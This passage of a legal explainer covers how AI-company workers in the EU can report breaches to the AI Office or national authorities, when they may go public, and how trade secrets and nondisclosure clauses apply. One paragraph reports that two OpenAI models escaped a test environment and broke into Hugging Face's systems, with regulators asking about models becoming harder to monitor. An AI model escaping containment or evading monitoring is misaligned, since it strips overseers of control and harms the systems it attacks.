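| What it covers | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Only AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 |
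| Anonymous? | Yes, if the user wishes | No | No |
| How to submit | Online, with a secure inbox | Online form | Signed form sent by email |

The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about those articles, but only from companies that build on the models. Of the three channels, the whistleblower tool is the only one an individual can use to report that a provider never assessed a model's systemic risks. An independent researcher who discovers this can write to the AI Office, but may have no dedicated channel.

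The Commission is inconsistent about whether deployers' staff can use the whistleblower tool. Its page on the tool mentions only providers, but its page on complaints also mentions deployers. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page by Latvia's central bank, includes deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Including them would let few additional people use the tool, because national authorities supervise most deployers.

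### Is it safer to report to a national authority?

The Directive defines a competent authority as a national authority, so the AI Office is not one. Articles 11 to 14 require member states to give their authorities adequate resources, independent channels and trained staff. Member states must also ensure that these authorities publish clear information and review their procedures at least every three years. These articles do not bind the AI Office, but it has promised to meet some of the same standards. If it broke this promise, a whistleblower could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies.

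Under Article 6(4), people who report breaches to "relevant" EU bodies qualify for protection under the same conditions as people who report externally. According to the recitals, several EU bodies already had reporting channels, but these mainly offered confidentiality, and the people who used them should have the same minimum protection as other whistleblowers. German law, for example, extends its ban on retaliation to people who report breaches of EU law to the competent EU bodies. An engineer in Munich whose company dismisses her for reporting a skipped safety test to the AI Office can therefore bring the same claim as if she had reported to a German authority.

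The AI Office can keep a worker's identity confidential, but it cannot order her employer to take her back if she is fired. She would need a national court or authority for that. *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, a post by the whistleblower-support nonprofit Blueprint for Free Speech, is therefore misleading when it refers to the AI Office's "powers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation".

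A national authority is still the better choice for some workers. When a risk involves no breach of law, a country may protect workers only if they report it to a national authority, as Sweden appears to do. A country may also have failed to transpose Article 6(4) of the Directive properly. National authorities can also offer more help after retaliation. Article 20 entitles whistleblowers to these authorities' help in dealing with the bodies responsible for protecting them, and some countries let the authorities certify that a person qualifies for protection.

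For most reports about general-purpose models, the advantages of going to a national authority are small compared with the benefit of going directly to the AI Office, which enforces the rules. A national authority would have to pass the report on, which takes time and may involve more people. It may also refuse anonymous reports, which the AI Office accepts. A worker who is unsure about her national law can report to both.

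### Reports that the AI Office welcomes but the Directive may not protect

When the tool opened, the Commission invited reports of possible AI Act violations and information "on any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as AIWI quotes it. The Commission's current page refers to "harmful practices or other violations", which may cover only breaches.

The Commission's original invitation would cover a researcher in Munich who thinks her company's safeguards against biological-weapons misuse fail too often, even if the company has broken no law. The AI Office could act on her test results without a breach, but Article 6(4) of the Whistleblower Directive protects only reports of breaches. She could therefore lose her job for reporting and have no claim under the German whistleblower statute.

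AIWI says that the AI Office will advise people on the whistleblowing process and on whether the tool is the right channel. Before sending anything sensitive, she could ask anonymously, in general terms, whether a safeguard that fails in one attempt in fifty might breach Article 55. Officials may well decline to answer a hypothetical question, but if they said it might be a breach, their reply would help show that she had reasonable grounds when she later made a full report.

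### Who supervises what

To find the right authority, a worker needs to consider what the breach concerns, who built the system and who is using it.

| What the worker reports | Who supervises it |
| --- | --- |
| A developer released a model with systemic risk without adversarial testing | AI Office |
| A developer's own chatbot does not tell users that they are talking to an AI | AI Office |
| An AI system built into YouTube manipulates users in a way that the AI Act bans | AI Office |
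| A start-up uses another company's model to build a tool that monitors call-centre workers' emotions | National authority |
| An employer uses a developer's chatbot to infer its employees' emotions | National authority |
| A developer's own AI system, which controls part of a power grid, lacks a required safeguard | National authority |
| An EU agency uses a banned AI system | European Data Protection Supervisor |

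The power grid example falls under one of the exceptions to the AI Office's responsibility for developers' own systems. Another exception covers systems for the administration of justice. PPC Land notes that the complaint tool's page leaves out the exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions, so a bank worker should check Article 75 of the AI Act itself.

These exceptions don't apply to the underlying model. If a developer builds a medical device on its own model, a national authority supervises the device and the AI Office supervises the model. An engineer who finds faults in both may have to send a report to each authority.

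### National reporting offices

Article 11 of the Directive requires every member state to designate authorities to receive external reports. These may differ from the authorities that enforce the AI Act. For example, a market surveillance authority may accept complaints about AI from anyone without being designated to receive whistleblower reports. Protection can depend on using the right channel, so it helps a worker to check whether an authority is designated before reporting to it.

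In Germany, the default is the federal external reporting office, part of the Federal Office of Justice. It takes reports that no specialised office covers, which can now include reports of AI Act breaches. In Ireland, a worker can report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports to a suitable authority. In France, the Défenseur des droits, an independent rights ombudsman, can direct whistleblowers to the right body. The French decree that lists these bodies by field dates from 2022, two years before EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act, so a worker should check whether the government has since updated it.

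Other countries may be less prepared. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after enforcement began, says that effective enforcement will also depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.

Even a well-established national office may achieve little. Ralf Kölbel, a professor at LMU Munich, studied the first 18 months of Germany's federal external whistleblowing office, from July 2023 to December 2024. According to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Empirical Study Reveals Limited Enforcement Impact for Federal External Whistleblowing Office*, the office received 2,212 reports and initially considered the conduct described in 63% of them potentially punishable. It forwarded only 342 cases to other authorities, including 108 to prosecutors. None of those 108 cases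 had led to prosecution or sanctions by the end of 2024.

Some of those cases were still recent, and none was a report under the AI Act, which the German statute did not yet cover. But the figures weaken the argument that national authorities are the safer choice, because workers who risk reporting also want the problem fixed.

### Reports sent to the wrong authority

Under Article 11(6) of the Directive, a national authority that receives a report it is not competent to deal with must send it securely to the competent authority within a reasonable time. It must also tell the whistleblower about the transfer without delay.

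If the report concerns an AI system that the AI Office supervises, the EU's Omnibus also lets a national market surveillance authority formally ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give good reasons for suspecting an infringement, but it does not have to identify the whistleblower. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, so contacting it directly is the better option for a whistleblower reporting an urgent breach, such as one involving a product launch next month.

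If the AI Office receives a report meant for a national authority, AIWI says the Office will refer it to the appropriate national channel. AIWI also believes a whistleblower keeps her protection if the AI Office turns out to be the wrong recipient. Article 11(6) supports this view, since it treats a misdirected message as a report. However, Article 6(4) covers reports to "relevant" EU bodies, and an employer could argue that the AI Office is not relevant to a hiring tool it does not supervise. Once the AI Office tells her that the matter is outside its competence, she should send the report to the national reporting office herself and keep proof of both submissions.

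### The German courts' narrow approach

Whistleblowing Monitor's *Status of Implementation* (2026) noted in April 2026 that a German ruling limiting protection for external reports had caused concern, but did not name the case. The most authoritative recent judgment, the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Urteil vom 4. Dezember 2025* (2025), applies to both internal and external reports. Germany's highest labour court ruled on a dismissal during the first months of employment, before general protection against dismissal begins. It held that the whistleblower statute does not protect a worker merely because he claims that his employer punished him for learning of a breach. The detriment must be causally linked to a report or public disclosure.

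This is consistent with the Directive's definition of retaliation, but the statute may not protect an evaluator if managers dismiss her for finding that a safety test is missing before she reports it. It is therefore risky to spend months collecting evidence after managers have noticed what she found.

The ruling also creates a difficulty for people who report anonymously to the AI Office. Confidentiality makes retaliation less likely but can also make it harder to prove, since an employer cannot have dismissed a worker over a report it neither knew about nor suspected.

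Under German law, protection can also depend on who receives the report. Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Whistleblower Kündigung wegen öffentlicher Anzeige* (2026) describes an employee who emailed sweeping accusations to his employer's outside partners. The statute did not protect him, partly because he had used neither an internal nor an external reporting office. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes only to a market surveillance authority could go unprotected if that authority is not also an official reporting office.

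In May 2026, an appeal court in Lower Saxony rejected claims for damages that two managers, reportedly at Volkswagen, had brought under the statute. The managers may appeal to the federal court, according to Heuking's *LAG Lower Saxony Dismisses Damages Claims of Two Whistleblowers* (2026), so the law may still develop.

### Can the AI Office act on a report?

The AI Office employs more than 125 people in six units, according to the European Commission, but much of its work is unrelated to enforcement. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but makes this subject to the EU's normal budget process, so it does not guarantee a particular number of staff.

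The AI Office's powers also depend on what it is investigating. For the AI systems it supervises, the Omnibus lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to preserve documents. A preservation order could be vital if a whistleblower warns that managers are deleting the results of failed tests. For general-purpose models, the AI Act relies mainly on requests for information and evaluations of the model, so officials depend more on the company's answers.

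The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so these requests give insiders something new to report. If the company in the lawful-risk case falsely tells the AI Office that its safeguards have never failed in testing, the researcher who ran the tests has a breach to report, even if the release itself was lawful.

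The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from both developers after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. According to Uuk, the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

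By 6 December, the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and could open formal proceedings as early as that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). That dispute could delay a penalty, but an insider can still have reasonable grounds for reporting such an incident.

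These steps show that the AI Office is willing to confront the largest developers. However, OpenAI had already publicly confirmed the Hugging Face attack, so they do not show how the Office handles a confidential report. They also took months, and an engineer who reports a cancelled safety test may need an answer before a release the following week.

The AI Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They call for more capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. Insiders could help check both kinds of claim, but only if they trust the whistleblower tool enough to use it. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on how many reports it has received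 or what happened to them. Publishing those figures each year would help workers judge whether reporting is worth the risk.

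## When may an AI worker go public?

The Directive usually protects a worker who makes a breach public only if an authority has first had a chance to act. Under Article 15, she can go public at once if the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. The Directive does not protect a worker who discloses a danger, even a grave one, if her company has broken no rule.

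According to the Directive's recitals, going public includes talking to a newspaper, posting on social media, and giving information to elected officials, civil society organisations or trade unions. An engineer who emails confidential test results to a member of parliament or an AI safety nonprofit may therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who posts them online. If she only wants advice, she can describe the problem in general terms without sharing the results.

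### Article 15 step by step

A worker can apply Article 15, as it stands in the European Union's consolidated text, by asking five questions in order.

1. Does she have reasonable grounds to believe that her information concerns a breach? If not, Article 15 does not protect her.
2. Is she going directly to the press under a national system that protects freedom of expression? If so, the rules of that system apply instead.
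3. Has she reported to an authority without anyone taking appropriate action in time? If so, she may go public.
4. Does she have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest? If so, she may go public at once.
5. Does she have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success? If so, she may go public at once.

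If none of these routes is open, she needs to report to an authority before going public. Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough, but Article 15 requires an external report, with or without an internal one before it.

### When an authority has not acted

This route is slow because authorities normally have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. An engineer who reports on 12 January 2027 that her company has skipped the adversarial testing of a model due for release on 1 March would have to wait until at least April, and perhaps July, to go public on this ground.

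It is uncertain whether a report to the AI Office counts as an external report under Article 15, which refers to the Directive's rules for national authorities. Those rules do not cover the AI Office. A court would probably still count the report, because Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report externally, and it would be odd if a worker lost the right to go public because she had contacted the body that enforces the rules. She can avoid the problem by sending a copy to her national reporting office.

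She also has to judge whether the authority's action was "appropriate". Under recital 79, this depends on objective criteria linked to the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach. An authority can therefore act appropriately even if she disagrees with the outcome, for example if it examines the test records and finds them adequate. It may also close a case because the breach is clearly minor. Recital 70 mentions documentation and notification duties when discussing lesser breaches, which could weaken the case of someone who reports only that her company filed a notification late.

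A mistake is riskier when a worker goes public because her report failed than under the other routes. A worker who goes public because of an urgent danger needs only reasonable grounds for her belief, but the text on failed reports requires that nobody actually took appropriate action. If the AI Office has questioned her company without telling her, she could honestly believe that nobody had acted, go public, and not qualify for protection. It makes sense to ask the authority in writing what it has done before publishing.

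### Is a release next week an imminent danger?

An engineer learns that her company will release a model with systemic risk next Monday, although nobody has assessed whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The imminent release is not enough on its own, because Article 15 requires the danger to be imminent or manifest.

The worker can argue that the danger begins as soon as strangers can use the model, and that a rule requiring her to wait three months would be useless. She also needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach "may" constitute such a danger.

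The company can reply that a missing test does not show that the model is dangerous, and that any misuse could be months away. It can also cite recital 62, which gives the need for urgent action to protect people's health and safety as a reason to bypass the internal channel and go to an authority. On this view, urgency entitles the worker to go straight to the AI Office, but not to a journalist.

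A worker's case for going public is strongest if the company plans to publish the model's weights. Once other people have downloaded them, nobody can recall every copy, so an authority that acts after that will be too late. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can restrict or withdraw access, so the worker has more reason to try the AI Office first. Even then, evidence of danger could justify going public, because withdrawing a model does not undo an attack already carried out with it.

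In either case, an urgent report to the AI Office stating the release date would help her. Article 15 does not require this if the danger is imminent, but she could more easily defend going public if the AI Office had not replied as the date approached.

### Can a small chance of catastrophe be enough?

Article 15 gives "a risk of irreversible damage" as an example of an imminent or manifest danger. A worker could argue that a 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack qualifies, because deaths are irreversible and the word "risk" sets no minimum probability. Recital 80 supports this argument, since it lists a risk of irreversible damage as an alternative to imminent or manifest danger.

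However, a recital cannot override the article, and the article's other example is an emergency, so a court could conclude that the risk must be similarly pressing. Almost any safety breach carries a tiny risk of death. If that were enough, workers would rarely need to contact an authority before going public.

The most sensible reading lies between these positions. As with a claim under the Convention, a very severe harm could make up for a fairly low probability, but only if the worker has evidence, such as internal test results, that this particular breach creates a real danger. The danger may not have to be imminent, since Article 15 covers "imminent or manifest" danger, and the company's own test results could make a more distant danger manifest.

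The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions. National courts may have ruled on them in cases from other industries, but any such rulings are hard to find, and the Government Accountability Project did not think a full comparison of national case law was feasible. An AI worker who goes public because of an imminent danger would probably be a test case.

### Retaliation, lost evidence and small authorities

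A worker may also skip the authority if reporting to it would risk retaliation. Every whistleblower faces some risk, so a general fear is unlikely to be enough. The worker would have a better case if a manager had threatened to dismiss anyone who contacted the AI Office, or if an official had already revealed a colleague's identity to the company. The company could answer that the AI Office accepts anonymous reports, but anonymity offers little protection if only three people knew about the breach.

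The remaining ground for going public is a low prospect that an authority will deal with the breach effectively. AI workers might point to the AI Office's small model-evaluation unit, which may well be unable to examine a complex model before its release.

This argument probably fails if the staff shortage is her only evidence. Article 15 requires the low prospect to result from "the particular circumstances of the case", such as when someone may conceal or destroy evidence, or when the authority may be colluding with the company or involved in the breach. A staff shortage affects every report. If it were enough, everyone could bypass the AI Office, including people whose reports it would have handled well.

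Understaffing could still support a more specific argument, for example if an official tells the engineer that nobody can look at her report until after the release, or if the authority has already ignored a colleague's report about the same missing test. Confusion about which authority is responsible could also support her argument. The European Commission found in 2024 that a few member states had not made it clear enough which authorities were competent to receive reports.

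Destruction of evidence is a more promising ground. If managers have ordered staff to delete failed test results, the engineer can argue that the AI Office would never see them. The company might reply that she could have sent the AI Office a copy, and if she could have done so safely, a court may ask why she went to a newspaper instead.

### Why the lawful-risk case fails

All of these routes require a breach. The Directive defines public disclosure as making "information on breaches" available in the public domain, and the breach itself must endanger the public interest. The researcher in the lawful-risk case therefore cannot rely on Article 15, even with excellent evidence that the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

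An engineer who reveals a skipped test on a model that turns out to be harmless may therefore be protected, while a researcher who reveals a much greater danger is not. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) criticises whistleblower laws more generally for relying on violations of the law, since nobody can disclose a violation "when no law exists to violate".

The researcher could rely instead on national laws that protect reports of dangers that break no law, though these laws may set their own conditions for going public. She could also invoke the European Convention on Human Rights, and a court would then weigh her disclosure under the *Guja* criteria.

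### Sweden and the press

Article 15(2) lifts the conditions for public disclosure when someone discloses information directly to the press under national provisions that establish "a system of protection" for freedom of expression and information. A worker who posts documents on her own social media account would normally still have to meet those conditions.

Sweden is the usual example. Its constitutional laws give people a broad freedom to pass information to the media for publication, with exceptions for certain secrets. Journalists must protect the identity of sources who want anonymity, and public bodies may not try to identify those sources or punish them. The information does not have to concern a breach. An official at a Swedish agency who believes that a lawful AI system is dangerous can therefore often tell a newspaper without contacting another authority first.

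Most AI developers are private companies, and the ban on reprisals generally does not bind private employers, except in some publicly funded services such as schools and healthcare. An engineer at a developer in Stockholm can still rely on the newspaper to keep her name secret. But if her employer works out who she is, she may need protection under the whistleblower statute, which means meeting its conditions for going public.

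### Narrower national laws and calls for reform

Some national laws make it harder to go public than the Directive does. In 2024 the Commission found that several member states had left out the circumstances that Article 15 gives as examples, such as a risk of irreversible damage or the destruction of evidence. A few had incorrectly defined the danger to the public interest or the risk of retaliation. These omissions matter for AI workers because an engineer who reveals an unsafe release of model weights would rely heavily on the words "irreversible damage".

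The Government Accountability Project judged that 22 member states substantially protected public disclosures that meet the Directive's conditions, three did so partly and two did not. But it counted laws with minor drafting gaps as substantially compliant, and a small gap can decide an unusual case. It named Cyprus, Hungary and Poland as restricting public disclosures, and noted that some laws do not protect any disclosures to the media.

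News Media Europe's *Whistleblower directive* criticised the Commission's original proposal for letting people go public only as a last resort and under unclear conditions. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public service broadcasters, repeated the criticism in April 2026 when it responded to the Commission's evaluation of the Directive. EBU (2026) asked for stronger protection for people who go directly to the media, and for a definition of media that matches the European Media Freedom Act and emphasises editorial responsibility.

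The EBU overstates how strict the Directive is when it refers to requirements to exhaust internal channels or prove imminent public danger. A worker can go straight to an authority, and she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the danger may exist. The EBU is right that the Directive's wording leaves workers uncertain, as the example of next week's release shows. The EBU's emphasis on editorial responsibility also makes sense for AI, because an editor can report that a safeguard fails without printing the prompts that defeat it. However, few editors could tell without expert help which technical details are dangerous.

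In Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, Marie Terracol argues that governments should close the gaps in national laws "instead of reopening the Directive". Closing those gaps would help workers in countries that left out part of Article 15, but it would not settle what "imminent" means or protect workers who disclose lawful risks.

### Open letters and leaks

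AI workers can also speak publicly without disclosing anything confidential. Suppose 50 employees sign an open letter that draws on published research and their own opinions to argue that frontier models could cause a catastrophe and that the EU should set a maximum failure rate for safeguards. They are taking part in a political debate, and the Directive is mostly irrelevant because the letter contains no information on a breach.

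A letter signed by AI workers becomes a disclosure if it reveals that their employer's latest safeguards failed in one of every fifty attempts, a figure the company has never published. The same information would be a disclosure in an interview or a leaked file.

| | Open letter on general risks | Open letter with an unpublished test result | Leak of internal documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
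| What the public learns | The signatories' opinions and facts that are already public | A confidential fact about one company | Confidential facts and the evidence for them |
| Does the Directive protect the worker? | No, because the letter reveals no breach | Only if the result concerns a breach and she meets the conditions of Article 15 | Same, and only for information she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach |
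| Main risk to the worker | Her employer considers the letter disloyal | Her employer accuses her of breaking confidentiality | Same, with a greater chance of revealing something dangerous |

An employer might still punish a worker for signing a general letter. She would then have to rely on ordinary employment law and freedom of expression, without the Directive's help in proving retaliation. But the employer could not accuse her of revealing secrets, and it would have little reason to claim that a measured letter about public policy caused serious harm.

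A general letter is therefore much safer than a leak for the researcher in the lawful-risk case. She can call for stricter rules and explain why safeguards that usually work may not be enough. But she cannot mention the test result that convinced her, so readers have to take her concern on trust, and her company can dismiss it as speculation.

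## Do trade secrets and confidentiality agreements block a report?

Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements do not block a report that the Directive protects. A worker is not liable for disclosing information if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. If the risk she reports is lawful, there is no breach to reveal, so she has to rely on an exception in trade secret law for revealing misconduct. That exception can defeat a claim for damages, but it does not stop her employer from dismissing her.

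### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943*), information must meet three conditions to count as a trade secret. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trivial information does not qualify, nor do the skills that employees gain through their ordinary work, so an evaluator who changes jobs can still use what she has learned about testing models.

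*Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026) lists algorithms, source code and research results among typical trade secrets. A company does not have to register them. A combination of well-known elements can also be a trade secret if outsiders do not know how the company combined them, so a training method built from published techniques can qualify.

Much of what a safety whistleblower might disclose meets these conditions. Competitors could learn a model's strengths and weaknesses from its evaluation results. Details of an unfixed security flaw would help attackers and could drive away customers. Model weights are often among the most valuable things an AI company owns, although weights it has published are no longer secret.

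Lawyers disagree about whether evidence of a company's own wrongdoing can be a trade secret. Under the Trade Secrets Directive's recitals, information can have commercial value if disclosing it would harm the company's business interests, and disclosing proof of a skipped safety test could well harm them. But the recitals also refer to a legitimate interest in confidentiality, which German law expressly requires. A company arguably has no legitimate interest in hiding a breach, and the legal researcher Brockhaus believes German law does not protect "illegal" secrets. A whistleblower would be unwise to rely on that view alone, because a log that proves a breach may also reveal how the company designs its tests.

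### Immunity under the Directive

Unless an exception applies, a worker who discloses a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement acts unlawfully, and her employer can ask a court for damages or an injunction. She may also be prosecuted, as Halet was in Luxembourg. According to the *Overview of National and Regional Trade Secret Systems* by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, disclosing a trade secret can be a crime in Germany if the person acts for their own or someone else's benefit, or to damage the company.

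Under Article 21(2) of the Whistleblower Directive, a worker who reports or goes public in line with the Directive's rules has not breached "any restriction on disclosure of information" and is not liable for the disclosure, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that it was necessary to reveal a breach. According to the recitals, this immunity covers civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability.

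Under Article 21(3), a whistleblower is not liable for acquiring the information unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". Under the directive's recitals, she may, for example, copy documents and take them off the premises in breach of her contract, read a colleague's emails, or open files she does not normally use. But if she hacks into a system, national criminal law applies.

It is unclear which offences the exception covers. NEIWA gives the example of a worker who secretly records a conversation to prove a breach, and cites the Commission's finding that half of the member states transposed this paragraph of the directive incorrectly. One proposal in its submission would limit the exception to offences that are unrelated to the report or in no way necessary to reveal a breach. A narrow exception makes sense, because a state could otherwise cancel the immunity by making all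 unauthorised copying a crime. Until the law is clearer, an engineer is safer using files she can open with her own login.

If a company sues a whistleblower for defamation, disclosing trade secrets, or breaching copyright, secrecy or data protection rules, Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive lets her ask the court to dismiss the claim because of her report. Under recital 97, the company then has to prove that she did not meet the Directive's conditions. A report that meets those conditions also counts as lawful under the Trade Secrets Directive, so the company cannot avoid the defence by suing under that law.

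This defence can still apply if an engineer committed a crime to obtain a document. For example, a prosecutor could charge her with hacking, and her company could still lose its trade secret claim over the same document.

### What is "necessary" to reveal a breach?

Suppose an evaluator in Dublin learns that her company told the AI Office that a model's safeguards had passed a test they had actually failed. She decides to report this to the AI Office and considers what to attach.

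| Attachment | Is it necessary? |
| --- | --- |
| A two-page summary with the original result | Yes, because it contradicts what the company said |
| The logs of the failed test | Probably, because the company could dispute the summary |
| The prompts that defeated the safeguards | Only if officials cannot check the result without them |
| The training code | No, because it has no bearing on the false statement |
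| The model weights | No |

The summary shows that the test took place and what the result was. The weights contain no record of the test, so officials would have to run the model to learn anything useful from them. If they want to do that, the AI Office can require the company to give it access. Sending the weights would also create a serious security risk without making the report more convincing.

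Even a worker who reports that a model's weights are badly protected does not need to copy them, because a list of the accounts that can download them would prove his point.

A whistleblower does not always have to send as little as possible. Some NEIWA members complain that they receive reports with little or no substantiated information, and an authority may not act on an allegation without evidence. The company could argue that the evaluator should describe the logs and let the AI Office request them. This argument is reasonable if the company is likely to keep the logs, but poor if managers have started deleting them.

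Under Article 21, the evaluator needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her disclosure was necessary, even though Recital 98 refers to a disclosure that "was necessary". It helps her to note why she included each document.

She has no such protection for what the recitals call "superfluous information". If she sends an entire shared folder that contains the summary and unrelated customer contracts, the company could sue her over the contracts. The wording suggests she would still be immune from liability for disclosing the summary.

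### Can trade secret law help in the lawful-risk case?

Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive protects a person who discloses a trade secret "for revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", if they acted to protect the general public interest. When this exception applies, a court must reject the company's claims for remedies such as damages and injunctions, as EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* explains.

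The exception covers some disclosures that the Whistleblower Directive does not, because it is not limited to breaches of EU law and does not require a worker to use a particular channel. But the worker's purpose matters, and the article contains no reasonable-grounds test. Recital 20 does, however, let courts excuse someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that they met the conditions.

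In the lawful-risk case, the researcher can argue that "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" must include some lawful behaviour, because the article lists them separately from illegal activity. Section 5 of the German Trade Secrets Act (Bundestag, *Gesetz zum Schutz von Geschäftsgeheimnissen*, 2019) supports her argument, since it covers "professional or other misconduct" as well as unlawful acts. According to *Protect your trade secrets properly*, a page by the law firm activelaw, conduct that is legal but ethically indefensible is enough, though the firm calls this point particularly controversial.

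The German wording also requires only that the disclosure be suited to protecting the public interest, whether or not the person intended to protect it. This could help a worker who also has a grudge against her manager. In France, Article L. 151-8 of the Commercial Code protects good-faith disclosures of "comportement répréhensible" (reprehensible conduct) as well as illegal activity, if the person aims to protect the general interest.

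As under the Convention, a court may see only a disagreement about acceptable risk and no misconduct. She could still rely on Article 5's separate exceptions for freedom of expression and for legitimate interests recognised by law, neither of which requires misconduct. A court would probably then weigh the interests much as it would under the Convention. The result is hard to predict, and *Die Ausnahmen vom Geschäftsgeheimnisschutz* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the German exceptions, starts from the premise that they need to be made more specific.

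A whistleblower who defeats a trade secret claim can still lose her job. Article 5(b) applies only to remedies under trade secret law, and the German Act does not affect the rights and duties of the employment relationship. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, adds that the Act is not exhaustive, so an employer can in principle also sue for breach of fiduciary duty when an employee steals a trade secret.

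A company in Munich could therefore fail to get an injunction against her and still dismiss her for disloyalty. She would have to fight the dismissal under employment law and Article 10 of the Convention. Winning the trade secret case would help her, because a disclosure that trade secret law permits is a weak reason for dismissing someone without notice.

### Nondisclosure and nondisparagement clauses

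Article 24 of the Whistleblower Directive also limits confidentiality clauses, because it prevents any agreement from waiving a worker's rights and remedies. A nondisclosure agreement can stop an engineer from giving training code to a competitor, but not from sending the AI Office the evidence it needs to show that a risk assessment was skipped.

A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. A researcher who signs one in a severance agreement can still tell the AI Office that the company never tested its model for dangerous capabilities, and he can say so publicly if he meets the conditions of Article 15. But Article 24 does not free him to call the managers reckless in an interview or to reveal a risk that breaks no law. In those cases, national contract law and freedom of expression determine whether the clause binds him.

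Other clauses restrict reporting less obviously. A contract might require staff to report internally or tell the legal department before they contact an authority. Both requirements limit a worker's right to go straight to an authority, so neither should be enforceable against her.

Settlements are harder to judge. If an engineer accepts €100,000 to end a lawsuit over her dismissal, she gives up a remedy that the Directive provides. Read literally, Article 24 might void that agreement, but then few employers would settle, and many whistleblowers would face years in court. The article mentions arbitration agreements signed before a dispute, which suggests that lawmakers were mainly worried about workers giving up their rights in advance. A court would probably let her settle her own claim but refuse to enforce a term that forbids her to report the breach.

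Unenforceable clauses can still keep people quiet, particularly if a company threatens to take back a departing employee's equity. Under Germany's whistleblower statute, agreements that restrict its protection are ineffective, but an employee who reads only her contract will not know this. Companies could solve the problem by stating in the contract that nothing in it restricts reports to authorities.

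### How authorities must protect secrets

Under Article 16(4) of the Whistleblower Directive, national authorities may use or disclose trade secrets from a report only as far as necessary for proper follow-up. They must also publish a clear statement of when people who report to them are protected from liability for breaching confidentiality, so a worker can check the conditions before reporting.

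These rules do not bind the AI Office, but Article 78 of the AI Act imposes similar duties on the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain through their work, have adequate cybersecurity measures, and delete data they no longer need. Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, so it does not always prevent officials from revealing a secret to expose misconduct.

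The authorities' confidentiality duties make it harder for an employer to argue that a report to them destroyed a trade secret, because information can remain secret when a limited number of officials know it and must keep it confidential. A newspaper owes the company no comparable duty.

### The employers' case

German employers objected to the exception for whistleblowers before the Trade Secrets Directive became law. *Trade secrets* (2016), an article by the German business associations BDI and BDA, called the protection of informants "unduly strong". Their concern is reasonable, because a company cannot make a secret confidential again once it is public. Under the Whistleblower Directive, a company that did nothing wrong may also have no claim against a worker who made a reasonable mistake.

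AI companies can also make a stronger argument, that some leaks could endanger the public. An ordinary trade secret leak usually harms the owner most. But a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen, or the weights of a model that finds unknown software flaws, could endanger people outside the company. A company has good reason to restrict access to such material, and one employee may be badly placed to judge whether it is safe to release.

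The Directive deals with much of this concern by steering most whistleblowers to report to an authority before going public. However, the necessity test depends on whether information reveals a breach, not on whether it is dangerous. If a worker publishes a working attack prompt, courts should usually reject the argument that it was the best proof that a safeguard fails, because the failure rate would have revealed the problem without it.

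Companies can also use safety as an excuse for hiding ordinary failures. Customers and regulators would learn a great deal from knowing that a safeguard fails in one of every fifty attempts, while an attacker would learn very little. Many of the stakeholders the EESC consulted suggested that overly restrictive confidentiality rules could undermine public scrutiny. The danger of misuse is a good reason not to publish attack prompts and model weights, but it doesn't justify preventing an authority from learning that a model failed a test.

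## What can a worker do about retaliation?

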